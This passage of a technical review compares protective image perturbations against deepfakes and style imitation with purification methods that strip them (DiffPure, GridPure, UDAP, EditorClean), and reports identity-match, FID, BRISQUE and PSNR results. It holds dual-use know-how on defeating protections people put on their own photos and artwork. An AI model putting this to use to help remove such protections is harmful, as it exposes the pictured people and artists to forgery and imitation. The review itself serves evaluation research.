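Researchers measure usability by giving the cleaned image to a generator and scoring the output. In editing tests, they apply the same instruction to the cleaned image and the unprotected original, then compare the two edits using PSNR, LPIPS and FID. These scores measure how similar the edits are, not whether the edit of the cleaned image is convincing. A convincing forgery scores badly if it differs from the edit of the original, even though it is no less harmful to the person pictured.

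For faces, researchers train a generator on the cleaned photographs, produce new pictures of the person, and measure how closely they match the real face. A face-recognition network, ArcFace, turns each face into a list of numbers, and the identity-match score is the cosine between the lists for the generated and real faces, with higher scores meaning a closer likeness. The average covers only pictures in which a detector finds a face, so readers also need to know how often it finds none. Many studies also report BRISQUE, which scores image quality without a reference image. Lower BRISQUE scores are better, but they can be a poor guide to quality when images have been through unusual processing.

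Chen and colleagues trained generators on photographs of one person with and without protective noise, and produced 30 pictures for each of two prompts. The table gives their results for Anti-DreamBooth with the simpler prompt. GridPure is a version of DiffPure that works on overlapping tiles.

| Training photographs | No face found | Identity match | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 3% | 0.69 | 7.0 |
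| Protected | 27% | 0.40 | 36.9 |
| Protected, then smoothing filters | 0% | 0.55 | 36.1 |
| Protected, then DiffPure | 0% | 0.61 | 10.6 |
| Protected, then GridPure | 0% | 0.66 | 46.2 |

GridPure restored the likeness almost completely, but the generated pictures scored worse on BRISQUE than those made without any cleaning. Chen and colleagues suggest that GridPure cleaned the images too much. The protection still failed for the owner, because the generator could reproduce the face again.

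Noise can be hard to remove yet offer little protection. HF-ADB puts stronger perturbations into fine detail, and Chen and colleagues found its noise harder to remove than that of the other protections. But even before cleaning, the identity match was 0.65, close to the 0.69 for unprotected photographs.

### Making a protected image easy to reconstruct

Zheng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion reconstructs clean photographs much better than protected ones. They ran its denoising process backwards to turn each photograph into noise, then forwards to recover it. The average reconstruction error was 0.004 for clean photographs and between 0.034 and 0.669 for photographs with three kinds of protection. Their method, UDAP, adjusts a photograph's encoding until this error falls to a level typical of clean photographs.

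The error compares the reconstruction with the protected picture, because the person removing the noise doesn't have the original. A low error shows that the generator can reproduce the protected picture, but doesn't show that the original has been recovered. The main comparison doesn't test this either, because it scores only the generated pictures. The table gives the results for celebrity photographs protected with MetaCloak, a protection designed to survive image processing.

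| Training photographs | FID | Identity match | No face found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 142.38 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Protected | 404.82 | 0.03 | 73% |
| Protected, then DiffPure | 332.52 | 0.31 | 54% |
| Protected, then GridPure | 325.74 | 0.35 | 48% |
| Protected, then UDAP | 264.81 | 0.53 | 24% |

Against MetaCloak, UDAP reversed about 53% of the damage to FID and 83% of the loss in identity match. The recovery in identity match matters more because MetaCloak is meant to prevent a likeness, even though much of its effect on FID remained. Against the older Anti-DreamBooth, UDAP brought both scores almost exactly to the level of unprotected photographs.

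The scores can move in opposite directions. When DiffPure cleaned photographs protected with Anti-Diffusion, FID worsened from 257.98 to 356.22, while the identity match rose from 0.25 to 0.33 and BRISQUE improved from 39.5 to 29.5. FID covers the whole picture and the variety of the set, while the identity match covers only the face. Zheng and colleagues also generated only 80 pictures per trained model, which is very few for FID.

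### Why a better cleaned image can give a worse edit

Zhao and colleagues scored both the cleaned images and the edits made from them, and their results show how far the two scores can disagree. They tested six protections, all built against one version of Stable Diffusion, using 42 pictures and 2,100 editing tasks. Their main removal method, EditorClean, redraws the same scene using a generator with a different architecture. A perturbation computed for one generator often has little effect on another, so the redrawn picture tends to lose it.

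The table gives results for DiffusionGuard, a protection against inpainting, in which a generator redraws a chosen part of a picture. The last column gives results for photographs that were never protected but went through the same correction.

| Correction | Cleaned image, LPIPS | Edit of protected photo, PSNR | Edit of unprotected photo, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 15.24 dB | Reference |
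| JPEG | 0.232 | 18.35 dB | 22.23 dB |
| GridPure | 0.117 | 16.58 dB | 16.61 dB |
| EditorClean | 0.106 | 19.32 dB | 19.58 dB |

GridPure's images were much closer to the originals than JPEG's, as measured by LPIPS, but the edits made from them were further from the reference. GridPure gave nearly the same edit score whether or not the photograph had been protected (last column), so almost all of the remaining difference comes from its own changes to the picture. These changes barely affect LPIPS, but they cause the generator to produce a different edit. JPEG changes the picture less but leaves more of the protection in place.

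The disagreement also affects the comparison between GridPure and EditorClean. On photographs protected with PhotoGuard, GridPure's images were closer to the originals (an LPIPS of 0.254 against 0.297), but EditorClean's gave better edits (17.52 dB against 16.11). Zhao and colleagues conclude that neutralising the perturbation matters more than restoring the pixels. In their results, however, GridPure scored only 0.5 dB lower on protected photographs than on unprotected ones, while EditorClean scored 2.1 dB lower. GridPure may therefore have removed more of the protection but produced worse edits because of its own changes to the images. This is uncertain, because a large error from those changes could hide a smaller one from any remaining protection.

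Zhao and colleagues say that EditorClean brings edits close to the "clean-image baseline". That baseline is the 19.58 dB in the last row, which comes from unprotected photographs that also went through EditorClean. Untouched photographs would match the reference exactly.

Training tests gave a similar overall result. In one, a generator was trained on a few paintings by each of three artists, and CLIP classified the generator's pictures by genre. When the paintings were unprotected, 99.7% of the pictures were classified in the right genre. Mist reduced this to 0.7%, and EditorClean raised it back to 99.3%. JPEG raised it to 90.3%, although Zhao and colleagues call the gains from JPEG limited. Genre is a coarse test of imitation, because a picture can be in the right genre without resembling the artist's work.

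### The same method on ordinary classification attacks

Zhao and colleagues also tested EditorClean on 1,024 ImageNet photographs that they had altered with AutoAttack, at 4/255, to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack did not account for the correction.

| Correction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% | 98% |
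| EditorClean | 69.0% | 65.6% | 95% |

EditorClean leads by 2.4 points in robust accuracy because it keeps more pictures recognisable, although a slightly smaller share of those pictures withstood the attack. The lead is small for a sample of this size. The test shows that a method for removing protective noise can also recover labels after a ready-made attack, but not how it would perform against an attacker who planned for it.

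### Protections built to survive correction

AntiPure, by Yang and colleagues, aims its perturbation at the purifier instead of the generator. They found purifiers harder to attack because a purifier like DiffPure has no vulnerable encoder, is not retrained on the protected images, and adds too little noise to change the broad shapes. AntiPure therefore targets fine detail. It makes the purifier leave a grid-like pattern in small patches and interferes with how the purifier adjusts its denoising to the amount of noise.

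After purification and DreamBooth training on celebrity photographs, the identity match was 0.61 with AntiPure, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for four older protections and 0.69 for unprotected photographs. AntiPure had a larger effect on BRISQUE, scoring 43.6 compared with 31 to 37 for the older protections and 15.9 without protection. Yang and colleagues accept that AntiPure may not hide a person's identity, and aim instead for flaws that let people recognise the picture as fake. That could help against deception, but less against someone who only wants pictures of that person.

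More purification made AntiPure's protection stronger. When Yang and colleagues quadrupled the amount of purification, the identity match (lower means stronger protection) fell from 0.64 to 0.60 with AntiPure but rose from 0.60 to 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth. However, AntiPure needs full access to the purifier, and an image's owner can't know which purifier someone will use.

BlurGuard tries to make the perturbation hard to tell apart from the picture. Kim and colleagues noticed that most protective noise lies in fine detail, where it makes a picture's frequencies look unnatural even if people can't see it. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions, such as an animal and its background, and blurs the noise δ by a different amount σ_r in each:

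$$\hat{x} = x + \sum_{r=1}^{R} M_r \odot G(\delta;\sigma_r)$$

M_r selects region r, and G is a Gaussian blur. The method chooses the amounts of blur so that each frequency band stays close in strength to the same band in the original picture.

Kim and colleagues tried seven removal methods against each protection and reported the result after applying the most effective one. In the table, FID measures how much edits of protected pictures differ from edits of the originals, so a higher value means stronger protection.

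| Protection | FID before removal | FID after removal | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

The 93% figure makes BlurGuard look better than it is, because its effect was by far the weakest before removal. In a test on 80 pictures, its FID after removal was only about 10% higher than AdvDM's. Its lead was larger for inpainting around faces, where it scored 162.9 and the next best protection scored 133.8. For imitation of artistic styles, Mist kept more of its effect than BlurGuard (194.0 against 181.9).

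Four of the seven removal methods raised BlurGuard's FID, one of them to 149.4. Kim and colleagues explain that a purifier that removes fine detail can push the picture further from its source, because BlurGuard puts little of its noise in that detail. But part of the increase may come from the removal methods themselves. GridPure, one of the four, considerably altered the edits of unprotected photographs in tests by Zhao and colleagues, and the breakdown by removal method in *BlurGuard* doesn't include unprotected pictures.

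In the latest of these studies, from March 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that EditorClean made pictures considerably easier to edit under all six protections they tested. Those six didn't include AntiPure or BlurGuard, and Kim and colleagues had not tested BlurGuard against UDAP or EditorClean, so the newest protections have not been tested against the newest removal methods. One result suggests that BlurGuard might be less effective against EditorClean. When Kim and colleagues computed BlurGuard's noise using Stable Diffusion and then edited the pictures with FLUX.1-dev, a generator from the same family as the one in EditorClean, its FID after removal was 74.3, only slightly above PhotoGuard's 72.6.
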